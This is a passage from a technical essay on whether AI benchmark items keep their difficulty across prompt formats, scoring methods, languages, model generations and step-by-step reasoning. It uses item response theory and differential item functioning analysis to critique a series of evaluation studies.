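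Statistical software often handles this by setting the average of the δ terms to zero, as in the second row. This is a convention for labelling the average change, not evidence that the average item stayed the same. To find out whether it did, the analyst needs anchor items or outside evidence. If the new condition is a larger token budget, for instance, the anchors could be items that every model answers using far fewer tokens than the smaller budget allows. If the models have supposedly improved at mathematics, their scores should also rise on a different mathematics test.

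### Designing the test

In a crossed design, every model answers every item several times in every condition. The conditions should differ in only one respect. If the prompt, the scoring method and the scaffold all change together, δ reflects all three changes, and the analyst cannot tell which one was responsible. Messing similarly requires that prompt wordings averaged together share the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Switching to step-by-step reasoning may change the construct, so Messing recommends treating it as a separate factor in the design.

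Repeated runs are usually more useful for comparing two models on the same questions than for estimating average accuracy. Wang compared pairs of models this way, so much of the difference in difficulty between questions canceled. The random variation in answers to the same question was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions, and averaging several answers made small differences much easier to detect. Messing estimated average accuracy on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a better use of the same budget. For that purpose, a new question is usually more informative than another answer to an old one. A DIF test is closer to Wang's case, since adding new items doesn't help determine whether a particular item has changed.

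The analyst can then fit the five-term equation as a mixed-effects logistic regression, which treats the item shifts as draws from a common distribution and pulls the noisiest estimates towards its centre. The analyst can test for DIF across conditions by comparing the fit with and without the δ terms, and can test whether some models gained more than others by doing the same with the γ terms. Messing's model has the equivalent interactions between items, prompts and models. *Skewed Score* (2025) demonstrates the technique on simulated data, with two graders in place of two conditions, and finds no clear sign that the graders disagreed on particular items.

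Log-odds are a safer scale for this analysis than percentage points, which can make equal gains look uneven, as they did for Ash and Cedar. In Messing's MMLU data, terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7 per cent of the uncertainty in average accuracy on the ordinary scale and 6.1 per cent on the log-odds scale.

Testing every item separately also produces false alarms. With 500 items and no real shifts, about 25 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should keep false alarms to no more than about 5 per cent of the flagged items, on average. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/500, and flags that item and all those before it. The limit for the tenth smallest p-value, for example, is 0.001.

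A summary of all the items is useful as well. The obvious one is the correlation between item difficulties in the two conditions, but noise alone lowers it. If Rc and Rd are the correlations between two reruns within each condition, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rc × Rd)

A correlation between item difficulties in two conditions means little until the evaluator has measured the correlation between reruns of a single condition. Suppose difficulties correlate at 0.78 between conditions. If reruns correlate at only 0.80, the true correlation between conditions is about 0.98, and the items' relative difficulties have hardly changed. If reruns correlate at 0.95, the true correlation is about 0.82, and some items must have become harder or easier relative to the others.

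Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how noisy their results are. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, language models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on each table question were more consistent from run to run, and the table questions differed more from one another in difficulty. The difficulty estimates for the table questions should therefore be more reliable and correlate better between conditions, even if a change of prompt affected both tasks equally.

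The last step is to read the flagged items, because some shifts come from faulty marking. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in about 8.8 per cent of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems. On one item, the marking rule accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A prompt that encouraged models to write out the cents would make such an item look harder, although the mathematics had not changed. Removing the faulty items moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth place to second among eleven models.

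### Do item properties survive translation?

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* is the fullest attempt so far to compare item properties across versions of AI benchmarks, in this case translations. Translation rewrites the item as well as changing the conditions of the test, but the statistical problem is the same. The paper tested 102 models on the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven. All were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. It then fitted the Rasch model, the two-parameter model and a three-parameter model separately for each language, and in Global MMLU for each of six subject areas as well. The third parameter is the chance that even a very weak AI model answers correctly, for instance by guessing.

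They measured agreement between languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every language puts the items in the same order. Unrelated orders give about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven.

| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU, range over subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Item difficulty carried over fairly well from one language to another. On MGSM, the correlation between two languages averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of 0.10. Noise cannot explain a figure that low, because when the researchers randomly split the models into halves and estimated discrimination separately in each half within one language, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61.

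That check covers guessing and discrimination but not difficulty. Each model answered each item only once per language, so some of the gap between 0.50 and perfect agreement must be noise, but the published figures do not show how much.

The researchers also checked whether similar European languages had inflated the agreement. They concluded that this had not happened, because W for difficulty on MGSM rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56, after they removed all the Indo-European languages. But W tends to be higher when fewer languages remain. When W is converted into the average correlation between pairs of languages, agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU. The European languages therefore raised the agreement somewhat, though most of it remains without them.

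The researchers had no clear way to match models on ability across languages, so they did not run a classical DIF analysis. A model that has seen little Swahili in training, for example, does worse on the whole Swahili test, and it is unclear what it would mean for its ability in Swahili to equal its ability in English. Instead, the researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. They then tested the remaining items for further shifts, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

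On average, 48 per cent of the tested MGSM items and 32 per cent of the tested Global MMLU items had significant DIF relative to English. In Swahili the figures were 63 and 69 per cent. On flagged items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. The DIF rates exclude the anchors, which are by construction the most stable items. If all the anchors are free of DIF, the MGSM average falls to about 36 per cent of the whole test. The method can't detect a shift that the anchors share, as the five-term model shows.

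The researchers conclude that translation affects science questions less than others, because the difficulties of science questions correlate more strongly across languages. Their DIF results do not support this, since questions in science, technology and mathematics were flagged most often (45 per cent) and humanities questions least often (24 per cent). The two measures can disagree because a wide spread of difficulties raises the correlation even when the difficulty of many individual items changes between languages.

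The order of the models changed much less than the items did. The researchers used the Rasch model to pick the most informative half of the items in one language, then ranked models not used in the estimation on those items. This ranking correlated with the full ranking in another language at 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. When they chose the items with the two-parameter model, the Global MMLU correlation fell to 0.78. The Rasch model may therefore be better for short tests meant to work in several conditions, even though the two-parameter model fits each language more closely.

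### Do items shift between generations of models?

DIF can also arise between groups of models in the same condition. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hard items have become easier for recent models than their general ability would predict. Data from METR, which evaluates AI systems and grades tasks by how long they take human experts, had raised this possibility. Before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, success rates on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour rose by 6 percentage points a year, and afterwards they rose by 37 points a year. On tasks of under a minute, the yearly gain fell from 10 points to almost zero.

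A Rasch model in which only ability rises predicts nearly the same pattern, with gains of 39 points a year for the first group of tasks and 2 for the second. Models had little left to gain on the shortest tasks but had become able to solve longer ones. Progress was clearly faster than predicted only on tasks of more than four hours, where scores rose 21 points a year rather than 13.

Even that difference is hard to interpret, because newer models usually run in newer scaffolds. When Meng and colleagues kept to one scaffold that spanned both periods, only one newer model remained for the hardest METR tasks. They therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that models answer without a scaffold, and used results for 66 models on 1,055 problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. Their test adds one term to the Rasch model:

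log-odds of success = θᵢ − βⱼ + η × newᵢ × hardⱼ

Here newᵢ is 1 for models released after the cut-off and 0 for older ones, and hardⱼ is 1 for hard problems and 0 for the rest. A positive η (eta) means that newer models do better on hard problems than expected from their ability. Meng and colleagues used the easy and medium problems as anchors. They estimated each model's ability from these problems alone and kept it fixed while they estimated η on the hard ones.

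They found an η of about 0.40, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from 18 to 25 per cent. This figure assumes that hard problems separate strong models from weak ones as sharply as the other problems do. If they do so more sharply than the anchors, newer models will do better on them simply because those models are more able. The researchers could not reliably estimate both η and the discrimination of the hard problems from the data, and the estimate of η even changed sign with the starting values of the calculation. With their best estimate of discrimination, which is lower than the 0.40 figure assumes, η is 0.74. It would reach zero only if hard problems were about 22 per cent more discriminating than the anchors. A Mantel-Haenszel test, which does not need the logistic equation, gave a similar answer.

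Similarity among models from the same family matters more. The 95 per cent interval for η ran from 0.09 to 0.60 when Meng and colleagues resampled individual models, but from −0.25 to 0.73 when they resampled the 11 model families. Leaving out OpenAI's models cut the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. The shift is fairly well established for this set of models, but the evidence that it would appear in another developer's models is weak.

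Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the estimate rose when the researchers kept only problems published after each model's release. A change in test conditions is harder to rule out, because many of the newer models reason at length before they answer. The comparison between generations is therefore partly a comparison between reasoning and answering directly. Meng and colleagues accept this because they set out to describe models as people use them. To isolate the effect of reasoning, an evaluator would have to test the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

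### Can invariance be assumed between models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot assume invariance even between two models tested in the same condition. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer can raise a model's total score considerably by training it further on legal texts. They say it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent in general. Truong and colleagues add that AI models differ in architecture, training data and training method, and that any of these differences could make an item work differently for different model families. They also stress that IRT estimates are independent of the particular items and test takers only when the IRT equation is correct.

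The example of law and chemistry is hypothetical, and it mainly counts against treating the MMLU total as a measure of one thing. Separate scores for each subject would largely deal with it. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* provides stronger evidence, because it finds such differences within single tasks. The researchers analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their latent space item response model places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map:

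log-odds of success = θᵢ − βⱼ − dᵢⱼ

The last term is the distance on the map between model i and item j. If two models have equal θ, the one closer to an item is more likely to succeed on it, so the two can succeed on different items. The analyst estimates positions, abilities and difficulties together from the answers, then looks at what neighbouring items have in common.

These items often shared the same correct answer. On a task called Web of Lies, one model got all 122 items right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another model got all the "No" items right and none of the "Yes" items. We would expect this pattern if each model gave the same answer every time, so their scores of 49 and 51 per cent may not mean that they are nearly equal in skill.

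In another pair, the models' totals over the whole collection differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 items one model was right and the other wrong. That is fewer than the roughly 2,830 disagreements expected from two models with these totals if all the items were equally hard and each model's successes fell at random. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis of 100 models, in which adding the map improved predictions of held-back answers in all ten trials, even after the researchers had allowed for each model's success on every combination of task and correct answer.

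These differences also affect rankings. The researchers estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular correct answers. Removing that part moved one of the two models from 396th place to 814th and the other from 344th to 97th. The typical model moved 61 places. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, because the adjustment can also remove real differences in skill. In a smaller experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment reduced the ranking's correlation with a ranking based on the text of the answers, from 0.98 to 0.88.

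There is also evidence that models have a good deal in common. Ilić and Gignac, whom Truong and colleagues cite, found that a single general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance across benchmarks among 591 language models. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that rankings of image-recognition models stayed stable when researchers rebuilt the test sets, though they argue that such stability depends on the models having the same training data. A strong general factor helps explain why a simple ranking is often useful, but models can still differ considerably on particular items.

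Evaluators have to check for invariance between models, but a failure there need not invalidate a comparison between conditions. If a model is unusually good at certain items in both conditions, that advantage cancels when the analyst subtracts one result from the other, just as ability and difficulty do. An advantage does not cancel if it depends on the condition, such as a preference for "Yes" that affects the score under only one scoring method. The item shift δ then differs from model to model, and its average depends on which models are in the study. An analyst can look for this by estimating the shifts separately in two or more families of models and checking whether the same items shift.

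## Do prompt format and scoring method change what a benchmark ranks?

Prompt format and scoring method can change how a benchmark ranks models, but studies disagree about how often, and much of the disagreement comes from how each study read the models' answers. Early studies found large effects. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed small details of layout, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, in prompts that included worked examples. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on some tasks differed by as much as 76 percentage points between these formats, and that the formats that suited one model often did not suit another. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues then paraphrased the instructions and found that model rankings under different wordings agreed only weakly or moderately. They proposed averaging over many wordings.

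Some of that disagreement may be noise, because Mizrahi's tasks had at most 100 questions each. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for one model at a time on different random samples of the same benchmark. With 100 questions per sample, the average rank correlation between two samples for the same model ranged from 0.46 to 0.89, depending on the model and the benchmark.

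### Templates in place of test takers

Testing every item with every wording is expensive. Polo and colleagues offer a cheaper method, PromptEval, which adapts the Rasch model. A template is the fixed text that surrounds each question. For a single AI model, the equation is

log-odds of success = θₜ − βⱼ

Here θₜ is how well the model does with template t, and βⱼ is the difficulty of item j for that model. The evaluator runs a small selection of template-item pairs, with every template and every item appearing about equally often, and fits the equation to the results. A template's estimated score combines the results for the items that were run with predictions for the rest. More elaborate versions predict θₜ from the template's text, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the distribution of a model's scores across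 100 templates with the compute needed to run two.

In terms of the five-term model, PromptEval's θₜ combines the model's ability, the template's shared shift and the model-by-condition term. PromptEval's equation has no item-by-condition term δ, so a better template must raise the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item. PromptEval therefore assumes that no item has DIF across templates. For example, if numbering the options lowered a model's accuracy only on questions whose answers are numbers, the equation could not represent that effect.

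The estimated averages can still be accurate when items change in difficulty from one template to another, because each template's sample is spread over the whole benchmark and the shifts partly cancel. Accurate averages are therefore no evidence that items keep their difficulty. An analyst would have to test that by comparing the predictions with held-back answers to individual items.

Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. The template made little difference to scores averaged over the 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, most models scored about 10 points higher with their best template than with their worst, and no template was consistently good across models.

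A 10-point spread within a subject can arise even if all the templates are equally good. Suppose a subject has 100 questions, and 20 of them are so close to the model's limit that each change of template is a new coin toss for each of those answers. The score then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best and worst of 100 templates will differ by about 11 points on average. Averaging over 57 subjects cancels most of this variation.

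### Is the sensitivity in the models or in the marking?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models, four of them open, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the open models both by comparing the likelihoods of the options and by having a second language model (the judge) decide whether the model's written answer matched the correct one. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with likelihoods and 0.5 with the judge.

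The order of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Likelihoods, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the middle two columns, because the last column includes three stronger commercial models that are easy to tell apart from the open ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended heavily on the template even when the judge, rather than likelihoods, was used for scoring. This may be because the four models perform similarly on these questions, but a ranking matters most when models are close.

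The two scoring methods also differ in what the model has to do. With likelihoods it only rates fixed options, whereas with a judge it writes freely and may explain its answer. Benchmarks with open-ended answers isolate the effect of marking better, because the rule and the judge both mark written text. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the rank correlation was 0.59 with a rule that counts shared words and 0.87 with the judge. On MATH, where the rule could recognise equivalent formulas, the correlation was 0.96 with both, so a good rule can be as stable as a judge.

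A judge's own prompt is also part of the scoring method. When Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 differently worded instructions for comparing four models of similar strength, the ranking changed under 36 per cent of the wordings.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. They take this as evidence of stability, which it is for average scores. But the other 27 per cent were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and on GPQA Diamond the share was 48 per cent. On ARC-Challenge, 14 per cent of Gemma 2's sampled questions changed in this way although its total score hardly moved, since gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out.

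Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways meant to preserve the correct answer, from typos and extra spaces to paraphrases. They used a language model to check 2,400 questions with the riskiest kinds of change, and it flagged only five as having lost crucial information. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (which anyone can download) in 63 per cent of cases.

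Any change of order counts towards that figure, even a swap between two nearly equal models. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. For 13 of the 15 changes, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91, about what two or three such swaps would produce. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so the results do not show how often the order would have changed if they had repeated the original test.

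However, noise is a poor explanation for the largest effects. The table below shows each model's average accuracy (in per cent) over the six benchmarks, without worked examples. In the last column, the prompt has five quotation marks at each end.

| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
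| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 |

Typos lower every model's score by a similar amount. If we convert the averages to log-odds, every model drops by between 0.30 and 0.45, and the order in the table stays the same. Quotation marks show a model-by-condition interaction: they lower the log-odds by 0.28 for some models and by as much as 1.01 for others, which puts Qwen3 8B below a smaller Qwen3 model.

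The scoring method probably accounts for part of this. Romanou and colleagues let the models reason before answering but scored only the letter inside an answer tag. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33 to 11 per cent, well below chance, most likely because many of its answers had no readable tag.

The models' ranking could also reverse on open-ended questions. On GSM8K, Qwen3 32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 11 points with the original prompts, but Llama led by 29 points when the prompts had padding at both ends. On the programming problems of HumanEval, word-level changes cut both models' scores to below 2 per cent, because the models copied the misspelt names into their code and it no longer ran. These changes arguably altered the task itself, even though a human reader would still understand the question.

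Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's right and wrong answers into variation between items and variation between versions of the same item. An item adds the most to the second part when the model answers half of its versions correctly, and nothing when it answers all of them correctly. The second part made up about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Besides DIF, this share includes shifts that affect all items and random variation between runs, so it is not a measure of DIF.

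Changing one character in a prompt can reorder models. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, using 30 punctuation marks and similar symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the separator, they could put any of the models they compared in first place. On ARC-Challenge, the gaps for the same three models were only 6, 2 and 10 points.

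GPT-4o had the largest gap, 46 points on MMLU, scoring 79 per cent with an at sign as the separator and 33 per cent with a question mark. Its average over all the separators was 69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the question mark was an extreme case. The gap between the best and worst of 30 conditions is a poor guide to the typical gap.

The separator can affect a model's answers as well as how they are marked, though a question mark is unlikely to have removed GPT-4o's knowledge of the subjects. On a task where the model had to look up an entry among the examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 per cent depending on the separator. The model's attention to the correct entry was 25 per cent higher with a line break than with a space. Su and colleagues also found that telling the model which separator to expect raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on a test of common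 sense from 30 to 58 per cent. Some formats evidently make it harder for a model to use its prompt, which a better judge would not fix.

### The fragility grid

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) provides the most detailed data on this question, with a result for every model on every item in every configuration. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice items in 26 configurations. The items came from ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

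In 24 of the configurations, which combined four prompt templates with six orders of the options, the model wrote its answer. In the other two, the evaluator compared the likelihoods the model assigned to the options as continuations of the question. All models ran at temperature zero. One configuration, with lettered options in their original order, served as the reference.

Scores varied widely across configurations. Gemma 4 31B had the highest score in the reference configuration, at 88 per cent, but its scores ranged from 31 to 89 per cent. Even Mixtral 8x7B, the steadiest model, had a range of 18.5 points. On average, 85 per cent of the questions that a model answered correctly in the reference configuration were answered incorrectly in at least one other.

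The order of the models changed as well. The average rank correlation with the reference order (Kendall's tau) was 0.42, so a typical configuration reversed about 29 per cent of model pairs. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 configurations, Qwen3 14B in eight, and Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral in one each. Llama and Mixtral practically tied with the runner-up, winning by one item and three items respectively, while Gemma and Qwen usually won by about 100 items or more.

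Parupudi then asked which items produced the score gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. An item is robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. Ten of the 11 neighbouring pairs had different scores in the reference configuration, and fragile items accounted for an average of 95.7 per cent of the gap. On the items that were robust for both models, five of the 11 pairs gave identical results, four differed on one item, and in the other two the differences cancelled out. Parupudi concludes that the order of neighbouring models is a product of the configuration.

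### Why ties on the robust items are partly expected

That conclusion does not follow from the ties. A robust item can separate two models only if one is right in all 26 configurations and the other is wrong in all 26. Two models of similar ability will hardly ever differ so completely on an item, even if the benchmark is invariant apart from a shared shift.

In a simplified version of the Ash and Birch example, the models have abilities 2 and 1, and each solves every item below its current level and none above it. Each configuration lowers both models' levels by the same amount, which varies from 0 to 2 across configurations. Ash's level therefore ranges from 0 to 2 and Birch's from −1 to 1. Both models always solve items with difficulties below −1, and neither ever solves those above 2. For every item in between, the configuration changes whether at least one of the models solves it. The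 two models therefore tie on the robust items, and the fragile items account for the whole gap. Yet Ash leads in every configuration, and no item has become harder relative to the others.

The same thing happens whenever the shared shift covers a wider range than the gap between the models. In the grid, scores moved by 18.5 to 58 points between configurations, while neighbouring models were at most 8.2 points apart. Small random variation has a similar effect. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of answering an item correctly in each configuration would get it right in all 26 only about 6 per cent of the time. The test therefore removes the items near a model's ability level, which are the ones that can distinguish it from a model of similar ability. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 items were robust for both models in a neighbouring pair.

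The results for individual pairs confirm that the fragile share is a poor guide to whether an order is stable.

| Higher in the reference | Lower in the reference | Gap, in points | Share of gap from fragile items, per cent | Configurations that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 100 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 4B | 5.2 | 100 | 1 of 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 99 | 8 of 26 |
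| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3 | 100 | 19 of 26 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | 0.1 | 67 | 21 of 26 |

Mixtral beat Llama 3.2 3B in every configuration, but its entire lead came from fragile items. The pair that changed places most often had the lowest fragile share, because the gap between its models was only three items, one of which happened to be robust. The last column is therefore much better evidence about the ranking than the fragile share.

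Parupudi considers the objection that fragile items might just be hard ones, and replies that items every configuration gets wrong count as robust. This is correct, but the items that flip most easily are those of middling difficulty for the model. Parupudi recommends comparing two models on the items that both answer stably, but doing so would discard most of the information about which one is better.

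The grid therefore shows that the configuration can change the order of models, but not that fragile items have DIF. A fragile item may have flipped because the configuration made every item harder, because it lowered that model's performance in particular, or because the model had no stable answer to it. The five-term model could help separate these explanations, and Parupudi has released the item-level results needed to fit it.

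### How much depends on the likelihood configurations?

Removing the two likelihood configurations reduces the number of winning models from four to two. It does not affect the contest between Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 14B, which involves only the 24 configurations with written answers.

The lower end of Gemma's range depends much more on the likelihood configurations. Its 31 per cent almost certainly comes from likelihood scoring, where it ranked ninth and tenth. With the options in their original order, Gemma answered the same 41 per cent of items correctly in all four written formats, so it scored at least 41 per cent in each. Parupudi does not report the 95.7 per cent figure without the likelihood configurations, but it would probably still be high, because 24 configurations are also enough to flip nearly every item close to a model's ability level.

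The ranking of the three kinds of change is more doubtful. For each kind, Parupudi calculated the share of items that a model still got right when only that choice varied. The average was 60 per cent across all six orders of the options, 40 per cent across all four templates, and 31 per cent when scoring changed from written answers to likelihoods. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most, and changing it gave the lowest share for nine of the 12 models. The scoring method also had the fewest configurations, three against four templates and six orders, and so the fewest chances to change an answer.

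But the likelihood configurations changed the prompt as well as the scoring method. They left out the options, so the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. A question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" is hard to answer that way. No model scored above 61 per cent in either likelihood configuration, and the share of items a model answers correctly in every condition cannot exceed its score in the worst one. The 31 per cent may therefore reflect the missing options as much as the scoring method. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to show the options under both scoring methods and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

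The order of the options affected some models far more than others. Gemma 4 31B's results held for 80 per cent of the items across all six orders, but Llama 3.2 3B's held for only 29 per cent. Fixing the order would thus stabilise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

Marking may also explain much of why the winner between Gemma and Qwen changes with the template. Gemma won all 12 configurations with the two simplest lettered templates, and Qwen won all six with numbered options. Parupudi treats one pair of templates as differing only in whether the options have letters or digits, but the lettered prompt also asks for the letter only. The numbered prompt ends with "Answer (1-4):" and has no such instruction. Models could write at most eight tokens, and an answer without a readable letter or digit counted as wrong. A model that opened with a phrase or an explanation could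 run out of tokens before it gave the number.

With numbered options in their original order, the top model scored 63 per cent, down from 80 with letters, and Gemma fell from 88 to at most 60. Failure to answer in the required form is a more plausible explanation than digits making the questions so much harder. The rule for reading letters could also make mistakes, because it converted the text to capitals before searching for a separate A, B, C or D. The word "a" in a sentence could therefore count as option A.

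The grid therefore does not refute Hua and colleagues, because it uses the kind of rigid scoring that they blame. Parupudi recorded how often the program failed to find an answer but did not separate those cases from wrong answers. Separating them would show how much of the reordering reflects knowledge and how much reflects the ability to follow a format within eight tokens. An evaluator choosing a model for a program that accepts only a single digit may care about both, but differences in the ability to follow a format distort a claim about scientific knowledge.

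### Do shortened benchmarks keep the fragile items?

Evaluators often save money by running only a small part of a benchmark. One common method keeps the items with the highest discrimination. Parupudi tested whether these are also the items that flip. Parupudi measured an item's discrimination as the correlation between getting it right and total score across the 12 models in the reference configuration, and its fragility as the share of models for which it flipped.

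Item discrimination and fragility correlated at 0.28, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.30. The 100 most discriminating items were fragile for 96 per cent of models on average, compared with 85 per cent for all items. Part of this relationship is expected, because an item that all 12 models get right cannot discriminate between them and is also less likely to flip. An item whose difficulty is close to the ability of several models can both discriminate between them and flip. Keeping discriminating items therefore tends to keep fragile ones, even if those items are not otherwise flawed.

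Parupudi next counted how many different models came first in at least one of the 26 configurations. The full benchmark had four such winners, random sets of 100 items had 5.1 on average, and sets chosen for discrimination had 5.7. Most of the increase came from having fewer items, and the choice of items added only about half a winner. The selected sets were also partly arbitrary, because with only 12 models many items had the same discrimination. Only 36 of the 100 items were clearly above the cut-off, and the other 64 were chosen by breaking ties. Parupudi averaged over 200 ways of breaking the ties and found between four and seven winners.

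Counting winners shows that small sets of items give less stable results, but it gives little information about the rest of the ranking. A more direct test would be to choose 100 items in one format configuration and check how well they reproduce the full ranking in each of the others. The study of translated benchmarks took a similar approach and found that items chosen in one language preserved most of the full ranking in another.

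## Does step-by-step reasoning make a benchmark measure a different ability?

Letting a model reason before it answers makes multi-step calculations much easier but often does little for other questions. The total score on a benchmark that mixes the two therefore probably reflects a different blend of abilities with reasoning than without it. No study appears to have confirmed this by formally testing for differential item functioning (DIF) between direct and step-by-step answers. The evidence comes from theory, from average gains on different kinds of task, and from a few experiments that switch reasoning on and off in one model.

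An evaluator can prompt a model to reason, for example with the words "think step by step". Researchers call the resulting text a chain of thought. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and some of these models let the user turn the reasoning off. This option allows the cleanest comparison, because evaluators can test the same trained model with and without reasoning.

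### Why written steps help some items more

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it starts its answer. If the model writes down intermediate results first, it can use them as working memory when it produces later tokens, and each new token adds another pass through the layers.

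To answer "What is the remainder when 17 × 24 + 93 is divided by 7?" at once, a model has to find the product, the sum and the remainder in a single pass, whereas a model that reasons first can write 408, then 501, then 4. The question "In what year did Alaska become a US state?" has no such intermediate results.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought substantially extends the sequential problems a transformer can solve if the chain grows in proportion to the input's length, but adds little if it grows only with the logarithm of that length. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove that on some sequential tasks no amount of training can make up for a missing chain once the input is long enough. In their experiments, small models that wrote down a running result solved problems of every length they tried, while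 models without a chain failed as the problems grew.

He and colleagues also erased open reasoning models' chains of thought on two sets of competition mathematics problems, which cut accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Switching reasoning off might reduce accuracy less, because these models had learned to rely on a chain and a developer can train a model to answer well without one.

We cannot tell from the theorems which benchmark items are long enough to need written steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models can often reach the answers to MGSM's school-level problems before they write out any reasoning, but rarely can on a multilingual version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Written reasoning should therefore help models more on some mathematics items than on others.

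### One recall item and one arithmetic item

Suppose two invented models, Elm and Fir, take a test with one recall item and one arithmetic item. Elm has an ability of 1 at recall and −1 at arithmetic, and Fir has 0 and 1. The recall item has a difficulty of 0 in both conditions. The arithmetic item has a difficulty of 3 when the models answer at once and −1 when they reason first. The Rasch model gives these chances of success, in per cent:

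| | Recall item | Arithmetic item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm, answering at once | 73 | 2 | 37 |
| Fir, answering at once | 50 | 12 | 31 |
| Elm, reasoning first | 73 | 50 | 62 |
| Fir, reasoning first | 50 | 88 | 69 |

When the models answer immediately, their average success rate is 7 per cent on the arithmetic item and 62 per cent on the other. Reasoning first raises their average on the arithmetic item to 69 per cent, making it the easier of the two.

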